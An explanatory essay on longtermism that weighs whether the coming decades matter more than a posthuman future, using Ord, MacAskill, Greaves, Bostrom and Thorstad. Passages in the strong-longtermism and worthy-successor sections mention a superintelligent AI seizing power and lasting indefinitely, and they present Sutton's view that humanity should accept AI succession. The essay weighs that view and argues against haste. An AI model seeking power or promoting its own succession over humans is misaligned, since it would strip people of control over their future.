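# Do the next 20 to 40 years of technological change matter more than the posthuman future they may lead to?

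## What it means for one period to matter more than another

Many people who think about the far future expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human, within decades. Sometime after that, they expect a posthuman future, whose inhabitants would differ radically from present humans in lifespan, mental capacity, number or physical form, and might include digital minds that run as software. They disagree about which period matters more. Some say the next 20 to 40 years (roughly to between 2046 and 2066) matter more, because what people do in that time may determine everything that follows. Others say the end state, the lasting condition into which civilisation eventually settles, matters more, because nearly all the value lies there or because civilisation will reach it whichever path it takes.

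People disagree about this question partly because one period can matter more than another in at least five senses. The same person can rank the coming decades above the posthuman future in one sense and below it in another.

### Five senses of "matter more"

The plainest sense is the amount of value a period contains. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws humanity's future as a curve. Its height at any moment is the value of humanity at that moment, by whatever theory of value one holds, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. If humanity now produces v₀ units of value a year, the next century contains about 100 × v₀. If the future lasts τ years at an average of v̄ units a year, it contains v̄ × τ. The whole future is then worth

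(v̄ / v₀) × (τ / 100)

times the next century. The left-hand factor is how much better an average later year is than a present one, and the right-hand factor is the number of centuries. Ord thinks that each could be a billion or more. The sum assumes that value adds up across time, which excludes some theories, such as the view that what counts is the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Granted the assumption, a few decades will lose this comparison against almost any long future that is good on balance.

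A period can also matter because the long-run total depends heavily on what happens in it, even if the period itself contains little value. On Ord's picture, the value of an act is the area between the curve with the act and the curve without it, and the two may not diverge until thousands of years after the act. Extinction is the clearest case, since it happens at one date and removes everything after it. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, takes this kind of importance to be what people have traditionally meant by the claim that our era is uniquely important, namely that it is important "with respect to how well the rest of human history goes".

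Someone with money or working years to give away needs a narrower measure. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, proposes influentialness, which is how much expected good one unit of resources does when someone spends it directly at a given time. (Expected good is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability.) He wants to know whether people who care impartially about everyone, present and future, should spend now or save for a better moment. Because the measure is per unit, a period can decide more in total than another and still be less influential. For example, MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, suggests that the twentieth century may have been more important overall than the seventeenth, but that one well-meaning person may still have been able to do more in the seventeenth, when there were about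 a fifth as many people.

Under MacAskill's definition, a person's influence depends on what they could do, so someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics would count as highly influential even if they chose not to. "Expected" refers to our probabilities, even when we assess people who lived long ago or are not yet born. The definition excludes investment because an earlier generation could otherwise always save its money for a later one, and so would never count as less influential.

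Mogensen finds the definition unclear at two points. MacAskill treats the ignorance of people in 1600 as reducing their influence, but by our probabilities it doesn't reduce the good they could have done. Mogensen suggests asking how much good they would have done had they tried to do the most good, using their beliefs to determine what they would have done and ours to evaluate it. He sees no similar fix for the distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill treats recruiting new altruists as investment but seems to treat changing a period's values as spending. If investment meant anything done for a distant payoff, it would include every act aimed at the far future. The definition can still be used to compare a grant now with the same grant in a century, but comparisons are unreliable if they depend on whether moral persuasion counts as spending or investment.

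MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the entire human future but had no way of finding that out, and he calls such a time pivotal but not influential. Our own time could be like that, in which case it would be better to pass resources on to later people. If you have a 60% chance of using a unit of resources well and some later person has an 80% chance, MacAskill thinks you should be willing to lose up to 0.2 units of value to pass it on.

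Bostrom (2009) argues in *The Future of Humanity* that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. Nobody may be able to say where a traveller will be an hour into her journey, while everyone knows where she will be after five. A person could therefore be fairly sure of the posthuman end state and quite unsure of the decades leading to it. But someone who wants to change the end state also needs to know which actions lead to which outcomes, and this may be easier to predict close to the transition. Holden Karnofsky, in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, grants that people in past centuries also affected what is coming, but thinks the effects of their actions were far more chaotic than the effects of actions close to the transition will be.

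A period can also matter because of what we owe to the people who live in it. The coming decades include us, our children and others to whom we have made promises, and our duties to them need not depend on how much total value the period contains. Ord says that his method covers only value, and that someone who believes in unbreakable rules must add them separately. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people who exist or will exist anyway. Most inhabitants of the far future would not fit that description, because which of them come to exist depends on what happens before then.

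Whether one period matters more than another also depends on whom it matters to. Karnofsky gives the phrase "most important century" two meanings. This could be the most important century for humans as we now are, because it is their best chance to shape what replaces them, or for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because stable civilisations with fixed values might spread from it for billions of years. If AI that automates science and technology arrives this century, he puts the chance of the first at 50% or more and the second at 25% or more, as rough indications. He adds that some past century may have been the most important one for chimpanzees, and that a digital person in 2080 might make the same claim for a single decade.

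### A worked example

Suppose that the coming decades contain 1 unit of value. Suppose that the far future contains 1,000,000 units if it goes well and 100,000 if it goes badly. (The numbers are invented.) An act that raises the chance of the good outcome by 1 in 10,000 is worth

1/10,000 × (1,000,000 − 100,000) = 90 units,

ninety times everything the decades contain. Now suppose that both routes lead to the same outcome. The difference inside the bracket is zero, and the act is worth nothing, apart from any good it does along the way.

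The end state holds most of the value in both versions of the example, since even the bad future holds 100,000 times as much as the decades do. The coming decades decide the outcome only if the two possible futures differ in value and something done in those decades affects which one comes about. Both claims can be true, and the end state's large value is part of the reason to care about the decades, because without it the difference in value between the two futures would be small.

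People can also disagree about how long an act's effects last and when the effort would achieve most. If the act in the example shifts the odds as before, but its effect has only a 1 in 100 chance of surviving later upheavals, it is worth 0.9 units, slightly less than the decades themselves. If the effect is instead as lasting as before, but people in 2200 could shift the odds by 2 in 10,000 with the same effort, their act would be worth 180 units. The effort should then wait, even though the estimate of the far future's size has not changed.

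The example also shows how much small changes in probability can matter. An act that made the coming decades a tenth better would be worth 0.1 units. An act aimed at the far future would match that if it moved the odds by just 1 in 9 million. The arithmetic doesn't show whether anyone can recognise a shift that small, or tell an improvement from a setback.

People who stress the end state and people who stress the coming decades would mostly accept this calculation. They share longtermism, which Ord describes as a moral outlook that takes humanity's vast possible future seriously. Strong longtermism is the further claim that the value of our most important choices depends mainly on their effects on the very long-run future. MacAskill noticed that people who accept it also tend to believe the hinge of history claim, that people alive about now have exceptional influence over the whole future,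 and he objected that the two claims are very different. Strong longtermism is about where the value is rather than when people can affect it, so it could be true even if the hinge claim is false, for instance because people now can save resources for a more influential time.

What divides them is a set of facts about how history works. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) sets out five possibilities:

- Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years.
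- Darwinian pressure will push intelligent life towards maximal reproduction.
- Moral reflection will lead intelligent life to one particular higher goal.
- The choices of intelligent life will stay unpredictable for ever.
- Civilisation can stabilise many of its features for millions or trillions of years, but in many different shapes, so that early events settle which.

If extinction, Darwinian pressure or moral reflection determines the outcome, that outcome is basically settled already and the act in the example gains little. If the future stays unpredictable forever, nothing anyone does now will have a lasting effect. Only the last possibility gives the act anything close to its 90 units. *AGI and Lock-in* argues for that possibility, though it mainly claims that AGI would make it feasible, and it concedes that one could reasonably expect extinction, Darwinian pressure or moral agreement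 to be the probable result. People who hold a person-affecting view are the exception to the shared ethics, and they could agree with every forecast here and still reject the calculation.

### What the far future might be

"Goes well" and "goes badly" are placeholders. The attempt to fill them in that later writers have leaned on is Bostrom's. He calls a condition posthuman if it has at least one of these characteristics:

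- a population of more than 1 trillion persons
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years
- a large share of people whose mental abilities exceed today's human maximum by more than two standard deviations
- the power of most people, most of the time, to determine almost everything that their senses take in
- human psychological suffering becoming a rare occurrence
- any change of comparable magnitude or profundity.

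Bostrom admits that the list is vague and arbitrary. The list does not require anyone to alter human nature directly. His main illustration is uploading, in which engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons and run it on a computer. The resulting mind could copy itself in minutes or hours and need never age, so a society of such minds would probably meet the criteria for population, lifespan and control of sensory input. Apart from the item about suffering, the criteria describe what a civilisation can do. A posthuman future could meet several of them and still be terrible, so both the good and the bad future in the worked example might be posthuman.

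Posthumanity is one of four families of scenario in Bostrom's paper. The other three are extinction, in which humanity dies out and leaves no successor; recurrent collapse, in which civilisation falls and recovers in an endless cycle; and plateau, in which technology levels off for ever, near its present state or somewhat above it, before the human condition changes fundamentally.

Bostrom argues that extinction and posthumanity become more likely as the time horizon lengthens. If each round of collapse carries some chance of ending the cycle, and that chance does not shrink towards zero too fast, the cycle is certain to end eventually. With a 10% chance each time, the probability that it lasts beyond fifty rounds is about 0.5%. A plateau could be permanent only if barriers blocked every technology leading to a posthuman condition, or if the whole world refused those technologies forever.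 He allows that a very stable political system with strong surveillance powers might sustain a plateau for longer than a cycle of collapse could last.

Existential risk belongs to more than one of these families. It is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of what civilisation could become. The definition depends more on permanence than on the death toll. A pandemic that killed 95% of the world's population would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt civilisation. Permanent stagnation under a tyranny that could not be overthrown would seem to qualify, even if nobody died. In the worked example, an existential catastrophe could lead to the 100,000-unit future or to something far worse.

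Most of the writers in this debate expect AGI to drive the change, but they define it differently. *AGI and Lock-in* defines it as AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Other definitions are less demanding. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which requires only that systems outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and *A Definition of AGI* requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The choice of definition affects the argument because an AI that met the first one could take over all of the world's work, while an AI that knew as much as a graduate but cost more than one, or that could not run a power station, would leave much of that work to people. Institutions would then still depend on people whose aims change.

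A posthuman future need not come soon or suddenly. Bostrom points out that people who expect an abrupt transition usually also expect it within a few decades, but that the two beliefs are logically separate. A gradual transition over five centuries would also end in a posthuman condition, and in that case the next 20 to 40 years might be no more decisive than any other period of that length.

### Where the question came from

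The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. Writers on technology gave a shorter timetable. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated exponential trends in computing and biotechnology to a "singularity" around 2045. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) connected the two ideas by suggesting that accelerating technology might be bringing humankind to a critical phase. Parfit supplied the phrase "hinge of history" in 2011, and MacAskill started a debate in a September 2019 post by arguing that the claim was probably false. The *Hinge of history* page on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work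 out how to do the most good), names Parfit, Ord and Karnofsky among the claim's explicit supporters and lists contributions up to October 2025.

The debate has four main positions. Some people think the far future will contain nearly all value, so the coming decades matter mainly because they lead to it. Others think the coming decades will determine what the far future is like, and so matter more than any later period of the same length. MacAskill argued in 2019 and 2020 that later generations will probably have more influence than we do, because they will know more. Still others think the coming decades matter most because of the people who will live through them, however large the far future turns out to be.

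## The view that the far future holds nearly all the value

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the fullest argument that the far future holds nearly all the value. It defines the far future as everything from about a century after a decision onwards, so the next 20 to 40 years count as the near future.

Their thesis is about the most important decisions people face today, which they take to be how a society or an individual spends money that could go to any cause, and which career a person chooses. They claim that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. Near-term benefits can still be large on this view. Saving a child from malaria does a lot of good, but they think other uses of the money do far more.

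### The argument and its estimates

The argument has four premises:

1. An option is better the more total welfare we should expect from it, and welfare counts equally whenever it occurs.
2. The future contains, in expectation, a vast number of lives.
3. People today can alter that future in ways that will not fade.
4. Per dollar, the best attempts to alter it do many times more expected good than the best near-term spending.

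Greaves and MacAskill adopt the premise about welfare partly for simplicity. They argue that the conclusion still holds if one dislikes risk or gives priority to the worse off, but they concede that it requires welfare to count equally at all times. If welfare lost 1% of its importance with each year further in the future, a life a thousand years away would count for less than 1/20,000 of a life now, and the size of the far future would hardly matter. They reply that moral philosophers almost unanimously reject this kind of discounting, as do a good number of economists.

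To estimate the number of future lives, they multiply how long civilisation lasts by how many people live in each century. They take six scenarios from work by Toby Newberry:

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
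| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

These numbers are so far apart that the average depends mostly on the largest scenario a person gives any credence to. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, while a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the average. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of this average is at least 10²⁴. They also run the argument with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, which is about 12,000 future people for each person now alive. The lowest figure is for readers who give no credence to space settlement or digital minds.

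"The Case for Strong Longtermism" argues that people can affect the far future by influencing which persistent state the world enters. A persistent state is one that the world, once in it, can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time. If the world may soon settle into a better or a worse one, and we shift the odds, the effect lasts as long as the state does. Extinction is one example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve a second time. Another is rule by a superintelligent AI, which could persist because software can copy itself and need not age. The AI might seize power itself or receive it from an authoritarian leader. The paper uses these cases to answer the hypothesis that an action's effects wash out before they reach the far future. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has modelled this hypothesis in detail.

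The last premise requires a comparison of costs. Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as the near-term benchmark. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, which is 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and they estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. That is a reduction in risk of 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion, or 1 in a trillion for $100. Multiplied by 10¹⁴ future lives, it comes to 100 lives. Their other figures use the same method:

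| Lives gained per $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey, up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With 10¹⁸ or more future lives, every option in the table beats bednets. With 10¹⁴, reducing AI risk is the only option still open that does, and the AI figures have the least evidence behind them. The asteroid estimate starts from a known collision rate of about 1 in 150 million per century for the largest objects. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill say no hard quantitative evidence exists, and they rely on expert surveys and their own judgment. Their AI estimate could be 4,000 times too high and still match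 bednets. But it reflects conditions in 2021, when the one major foundation focused on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it, and they say this neglect is crucial to the argument. Anyone using the figure today would need a new estimate of what an additional dollar achieves.

Greaves and MacAskill also argue that people ought to choose these better options, even if morality involves more than producing good results. They think one ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high and the best option breaks no serious moral rule and requires only modest personal sacrifice. Choosing one charity or career over another usually meets those conditions. They compare such situations to wartime, when people lose the ordinary freedom to consume luxuries or avoid danger. They deny that the argument justifies atrocities, partly because there is almost always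 another way to achieve nearly the same long-term good.

### The cost of delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space, which seems to be a reason to hurry. Stars are burning now without anyone using their energy. Bostrom puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at about 10¹³. Advanced computers built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. A century's delay in settling it would mean the loss of about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Bostrom also considers the possibility that minds can't run on computers. With 10 billion biological humans around each star instead, the loss is still more than 10 trillion potential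 lives a second.

He still argues that a utilitarian should care much more about safety than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays we could realistically affect last years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth more than avoiding 10 million years of delay. His maxim for utilitarians is "Minimize existential risk!" The use of the phrase "astronomical waste" has since shifted in line with this conclusion. According to the EA Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste*, writers now mostly use it for what would be lost if humanity never expanded into space, or did so badly, and seldom for what would be lost by expanding late.

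Delay also puts galaxies permanently out of reach, because space is expanding. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) considers whether this calls for "a grand strategy of haste" and answers that only the proportion lost matters, which is about one part in 5 billion a year. The figure follows from the cosmology in *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021). A signal leaving Earth today could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years, and that radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume varies with the cube of the radius, the reachable volume shrinks by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion each year. That is three galaxies a year out of some 20 billion, or thousands of stars every second.

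If civilisation set out into space ten years later, it would lose about 2 parts in a billion of what it could reach. A forty-year delay would lose about 8 parts in a billion, and losing 1% would take 50 million years. These figures depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved civilisation's chance of surviving to set out, or the quality of what it did on arrival, by even 1 part in 5 billion.

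### Speed and direction

In a later paper, Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, separates the question of where we are going from the question of how soon we get there. The mathematics is in his work on humanity's trajectory. Suppose that all progress happened a little earlier, by an amount of time δt. On his curve of humanity's value over time, the whole future slides to the left. If something outside our control fixes the end date, such as the death of the Sun, civilisation skips a short period at today's level of value, v₀, and gains an equal period at its final level, v_τ. The benefit is approximately

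(v_τ − v₀) × δt.

This expression does not include the length of the future, so advancing progress by a year is worth the same whether civilisation lasts a million years or a billion, as long as it ends at the same level.

The result changes if faster progress also brings the end closer, for example because civilisation will eventually invent something that destroys it. Civilisation then skips a period of length δt at today's level of value, v₀, and gains no extra time later, so it loses about v₀ × δt. MacAskill, in a comment on the framework, points out that this depends on assuming that value accrues year by year. If value came instead from a fixed stock of resources, such as the energy in a set of stars, permanently speeding up progress would use the stock sooner without changing the total value.

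The value of reducing existential risk depends on the length of the future, because reducing the risk multiplies the value of the entire future. In Ord's example, raising the chance of surviving the near term from 80% to 81% increases the expected value of the future by 1.25%. If civilisation would last a million years at a roughly steady level, advancing progress by one year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, and Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve. If the future is longer, the one-year advance is worth even less relative to improving the chance of survival.

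A lasting improvement in how civilisation lives would also multiply the value of the whole future. Ord gives the example of humanity adopting better values just before its values become fixed. He warns that many such apparent improvements would have happened anyway. Agriculture arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably only made it happen sooner.

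How much weight such improvements deserve depends on how much the possible good futures differ in value. Bostrom's maxim implies that reducing existential risk should be the only priority. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this would be right if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively worthless, for instance because any society that survives will converge on a nearly ideal form. If many likely futures fall in between, a person who cares about the end state would also have reason to influence which future comes about if society survives.

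Suppose that faster AI development brings space settlement forward by ten years but adds one in a million to the risk of existential catastrophe. Settling galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach adds 2 parts in a billion to the value of the future. If the future lasts a billion years, using space for ten more years adds about 1 part in 100 million. The added risk reduces the expected value by 1 part in a million, some eighty times the two gains together. On this view, people should refuse acceleration that adds any noticeable risk, and should accept decades of delay for even a small increase in safety.

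There are exceptions. Ord notes that speeding up the right things, such as defensive technologies or collective wisdom, could lower existential risk, though the benefit would then come from changing the direction of progress. General acceleration could also help if it shortened our exposure to some danger. Delay also has a limit, because a permanent ban on advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom accepts that people whose duties are mainly to those now alive should give speed more weight, and he returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper on timing.

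### Worthy successors

These calculations apply even if the inhabitants of the far future are not human. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if they belong to another species or are not biological. Some writers on AI go further and hold that the end of humanity would be no great loss if its replacement were worthy. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and expected them to displace it. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI and not resist it.

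This position gets some support from the view that the end state is what counts. If a life is valuable because of how it goes for whoever lives it, then a galaxy of flourishing digital minds is worth as much as a galaxy of equally flourishing people. Greaves and MacAskill think that even after an AI takeover, the ruling AI might settle the stars and create an enormous workforce of other AIs, whose welfare would matter morally. They still count such a takeover as a catastrophe, because the value of the resulting world would depend heavily on whatever goals the ruling AI happened to have.

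The opposing demand is that posthumans should carry forward something humans value, though not necessarily human bodies or genes. Ord describes the danger as drift. A civilisation could survive for billions of years while its values changed so much that it never achieved its original aims and something very different took their place. He thinks it is unclear whether this would generally be for better or worse, but says we might be tempted to describe it as one civilisation replacing another. Whether such successors count as humanity needs settling because Ord's framework measures the value of "humanity", a term MacAskill finds vague. When a population of AIs takes over, the value curve may rise if they count as humanity, but otherwise it drops to zero, however well their lives go.

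The two sides disagree partly about facts. Machines that felt nothing would have no welfare, however capable they were, and neither side need call them worthy. Greaves and MacAskill say that the leading theories in philosophy of mind support the possibility of digital consciousness, but this doesn't establish that any particular successor would be conscious. Competition might also determine which successors spread, whatever their worth. The remaining disagreement is about whether what is good depends on what humans care about. Someone who thinks it doesn't can welcome successors with better values than ours, while someone who thinks it does will see successors who lack our concerns as a loss, even if they are content.

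The worthy-successor view supports haste much less than its holders may suppose. If successors would achieve 99.9% of what humanity could have achieved, and accelerating by ten years adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that they replace us, the expected loss is 0.1% of 0.1%, or 1 part in a million. That is again about eighty times the benefit of arriving ten years sooner. Acceleration would be worth this risk only if the successors were almost exactly as good as humanity's own best future, or better. If they would be better, the case for succession rests on their quality, and it would still be worth waiting to make sure of it.

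### Tiny probabilities and possible people

Greaves and MacAskill consider the objection from fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. Suppose you can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times more lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people you could have saved will die. A theory is fanatical if it implies that you should always take such gambles once the prize is large enough. Many people who accept expected value reasoning in ordinary life think it gives the wrong answer in cases like this.

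One reply is that the alternatives are worse. Greaves and MacAskill cite an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas about a series of gambles. The first gives a modest prize for certain, and each later one offers a very slightly lower chance of a vastly larger prize. If each gamble is better than the one before it, and "better than" is transitive, then the last gamble is better than the first, despite its minute chance of winning. To avoid this conclusion, a theory must hold that at some step no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a minuscule drop in its probability. That looks unreasonable too, and Beckstead and Thomas show that it leads to extreme caution in other cases.

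The second reply is that the probabilities are not so small. People wear helmets to reduce the risk of dying on a 35-mile bike ride, which is about one in a million, and this isn't considered fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, which is ten times as large as that one-in-a-million risk. The reply is weaker for individuals. A person who gives $10,000 towards the billion changes the probability by about 1 in 10 billion, and Greaves and MacAskill find hardly any everyday choices that depend on probabilities that small.

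The argument also relies on small probabilities when it estimates the size of the future. The estimate of 10²⁴ lives depends on scenarios, such as settling the Solar System or the galaxy, that a sceptic may consider very unlikely. Using 10¹⁴ instead avoids this problem, because that estimate needs no such scenario. But the case then depends on the AI row of the table, which is based on guesses about how much a billion dollars would achieve. Fanaticism becomes much less of a concern, and the main objection is that the estimates may be unreliable.

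Greaves and MacAskill consider the objection that we may not know how to help the distant future. A person in the Middle Ages who wanted to help it might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and would not have thought of hastening the scientific revolution. We may be missing something equally important. They reply that it is still rational to act on our best estimates, and that their argument needs only one option that does much better than bednets, so we don't have to know which option is best. This is a fair defence of acting under ignorance, but it gives no reason to think that our estimates are better than the medieval ones. Greaves and MacAskill themselves list the cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points in their case.

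The other main objection is to adding up tiny benefits across many people. A donation to pandemic preparedness gives each future person only a minute expected benefit, and the total is large because there are so many of them. Philosophers such as T. M. Scanlon deny that small benefits to many people can outweigh a large benefit to one person when we decide what we ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this view would also rule out some duties people clearly have. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or someone deciding whether to vote or reduce their carbon emissions, could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other particular person, yet in at least some of these cases there is clearly a duty to act. They acknowledge that none of their examples involves passing up the chance to save many identified people. A choice between AI safety and present lives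 may involve exactly that, so their reply is incomplete.

Most of the lives in Greaves and MacAskill's tables also belong to people who will never exist if civilisation ends early. On the total view, which counts every happy life as an addition to the good, their absence is an immense loss, but on a person-affecting view it harms no one. Greaves and MacAskill reply that in many AI scenarios a very large population will exist whichever way things go, and that the case for improving its lives does not depend on counting merely possible people as losers. The strictest person-affecting views reject this reply because the better future would contain different individuals from the worse one. The reply works for everyone else, but it supports improving a future that will be populated anyway, not preventing extinction. The asteroid and pandemic figures therefore lose nearly all their force, since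 they count lives that extinction would prevent.

### When the outcome is settled

A person can accept this whole argument without thinking that the present is special, because resources can be saved for later. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society could set up a fund that paid out whenever a good enough opportunity appeared, even after every current citizen had died, or could pay for research into what would help. Either would count as acting today for the far future, although other people would take the decisive action.

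Physics doesn't impose an early deadline either. Ord calculates that groups of galaxies will be able to affect one another for around 150 billion years. He expects that civilisation would need that time to keep its scattered settlements' goals in harmony and to set each settlement on a good course before they lose contact. We can't infer from the future's size whether the people who determine what most of it is like will live in 2050, in the year 3000 or in another galaxy. To conclude from its size that the next 20 to 40 years are important, one also has to show that something in those years will rule out most of the alternatives.

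## The view that the coming decades will decide the far future

People who think the coming decades will rule out most possible futures usually give one of two reasons. Some say that humanity is in unusual danger of destroying itself now, and that the danger will fall if humanity survives this period. Others say that people will soon build a technology that lets whoever controls it make their values permanent. MacAskill calls these the time of perils view and the value lock-in view.

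### Parfit and Sagan

Parfit made the claim at least three times. In 1984 he used it to explain why the part of morality about future generations matters most. In 2011 he wrote that we would soon be able to transform "not only our surroundings, but ourselves and our successors", and that if we act wisely for a few centuries, humanity will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period". In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union he went further. He thought it fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings. If so, he said, only we could start a civilisation that spread across the galaxy and lasted for billions of years, and ours may be the most critical period in the history of the universe.

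As MacAskill points out, Parfit hardly argues for any of this. The exception is a remark in the 2015 talk that a very large asteroid could end human history, and that the danger will be less once people have settled other planets. Asteroids are a poor example for his purpose. They are no more likely to hit Earth now than in the Stone Age, so if the present is unusually dangerous, the danger must come from what people have done.

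The astronomer Carl Sagan gave that explanation in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined that on many planets, intelligent creatures evolve, discover the laws of nature, and find that this knowledge lets them save or take lives on a scale never seen before. Some civilisations place limits on what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. On this view, Earth's dangerous period began with nuclear weapons and continues with engineered pathogens. It would end once human wisdom caught up with human technology or people had spread to other planets.

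An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, connects this idea to the posthuman future by arguing that this is the first century in which humans can transform or ravage the entire biosphere, and that the people who live with the results may not be much like us. The essay also observes that people can no longer plan sensibly as far ahead as they once could. Medieval builders worked on cathedrals that would take a century to finish because they did not expect life to change much in the meantime. We have more power over the distant future than they had, but we are less able to predict what life will be like in a century.

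MacAskill adds that a high risk of extinction doesn't make a period decisive. If the risk will be even higher later, those later times may matter more. If it will stay high forever, humanity probably has only a short future to protect. And if nobody can reduce the risk, it doesn't affect what anyone should do.

### What high risk implies

Thorstad argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and *High risk, low reward* (2023) that greater danger does not make reducing it more valuable, contrary to what most people would expect. He grants the longtermist's ethics and expected value reasoning, and disputes only what follows from them.

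He starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, this is 0.8v + 0.64v + 0.512v and so on, which comes to 4v. Suppose people could remove all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries. This century's v would be certain and the next century's would be 80% likely, with later centuries continuing the same pattern. The total would be 5v, a gain of only v, the value of one century.

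If r is 2%, the future is worth 49v, and removing this century's risk raises that to 50v, again a gain of v. A higher risk leaves more to remove but also lowers the expected value of the future, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. A fixed reduction in risk, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains 0.05v if r is 20% and 0.5v if r is 2%.

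This result greatly reduces Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate for AI safety, which is that every $100 spent saves 100 lives. Their estimate assumes that 10¹⁴ people are still to come. That many people will almost certainly never live if the risk stays at 20% a century, because humanity's chance of lasting even a hundred centuries would be about 1 in 5 billion. With 10 billion lives in each century, the $100 would save about 0.05 lives, only twice as many as it would save if spent on bednets.

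Thorstad tests several assumptions that might support higher estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. With a 20% risk per century, eliminating this century's risk gains 5v if the value of each century grows linearly, where v is the value of this century, and 45v if it grows with the square of time. If value stays constant, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century gains only about 0.56v.

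None of these versions includes a jump in value, which people who expect a posthuman future soon might well predict. Suppose every later century is worth a million times as much as this one. Removing this century's risk would then gain about 800,000v, even if the risk in each later century stays at 20%. But removing the next century's risk would gain the same amount, judged from today, so the jump makes safety much more valuable without making this century more decisive than the next.

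A fall in risk does make this century more decisive. Suppose extinction risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after it. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and those after it is 1,000v, where v is the value of one century. The 20% risk reduces that to 800v, so removing it would gain 200v, and Greaves and MacAskill's $100 would save about 10 lives.

Thorstad also varies how long the danger lasts. The table shows what people would gain by removing all of this century's risk, calculated with his formula and a risk of 20% a century during the dangerous period.

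| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20v | 16v | 9v | 4v | 1v | 1v |
| 0.1% | 200v | 160v | 83v | 28v | 4v | 1v |
| 0.01% | 2,000v | 1,600v | 820v | 270v | 30v | 1v |

The gain falls as the danger lasts longer, because removing this century's risk leaves humanity with all the other dangerous centuries to survive.

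Parfit's claim was about the next few centuries, and it could be true even if the next 20 to 40 years are not special. If the danger lasts five centuries, with a 20% risk in each, humanity has a 33% chance of surviving all five. Removing the risk from any one century, whether the first or the last, raises that chance to 41%. Singling out the coming decades therefore requires a reason to think that most of the danger lies within them.

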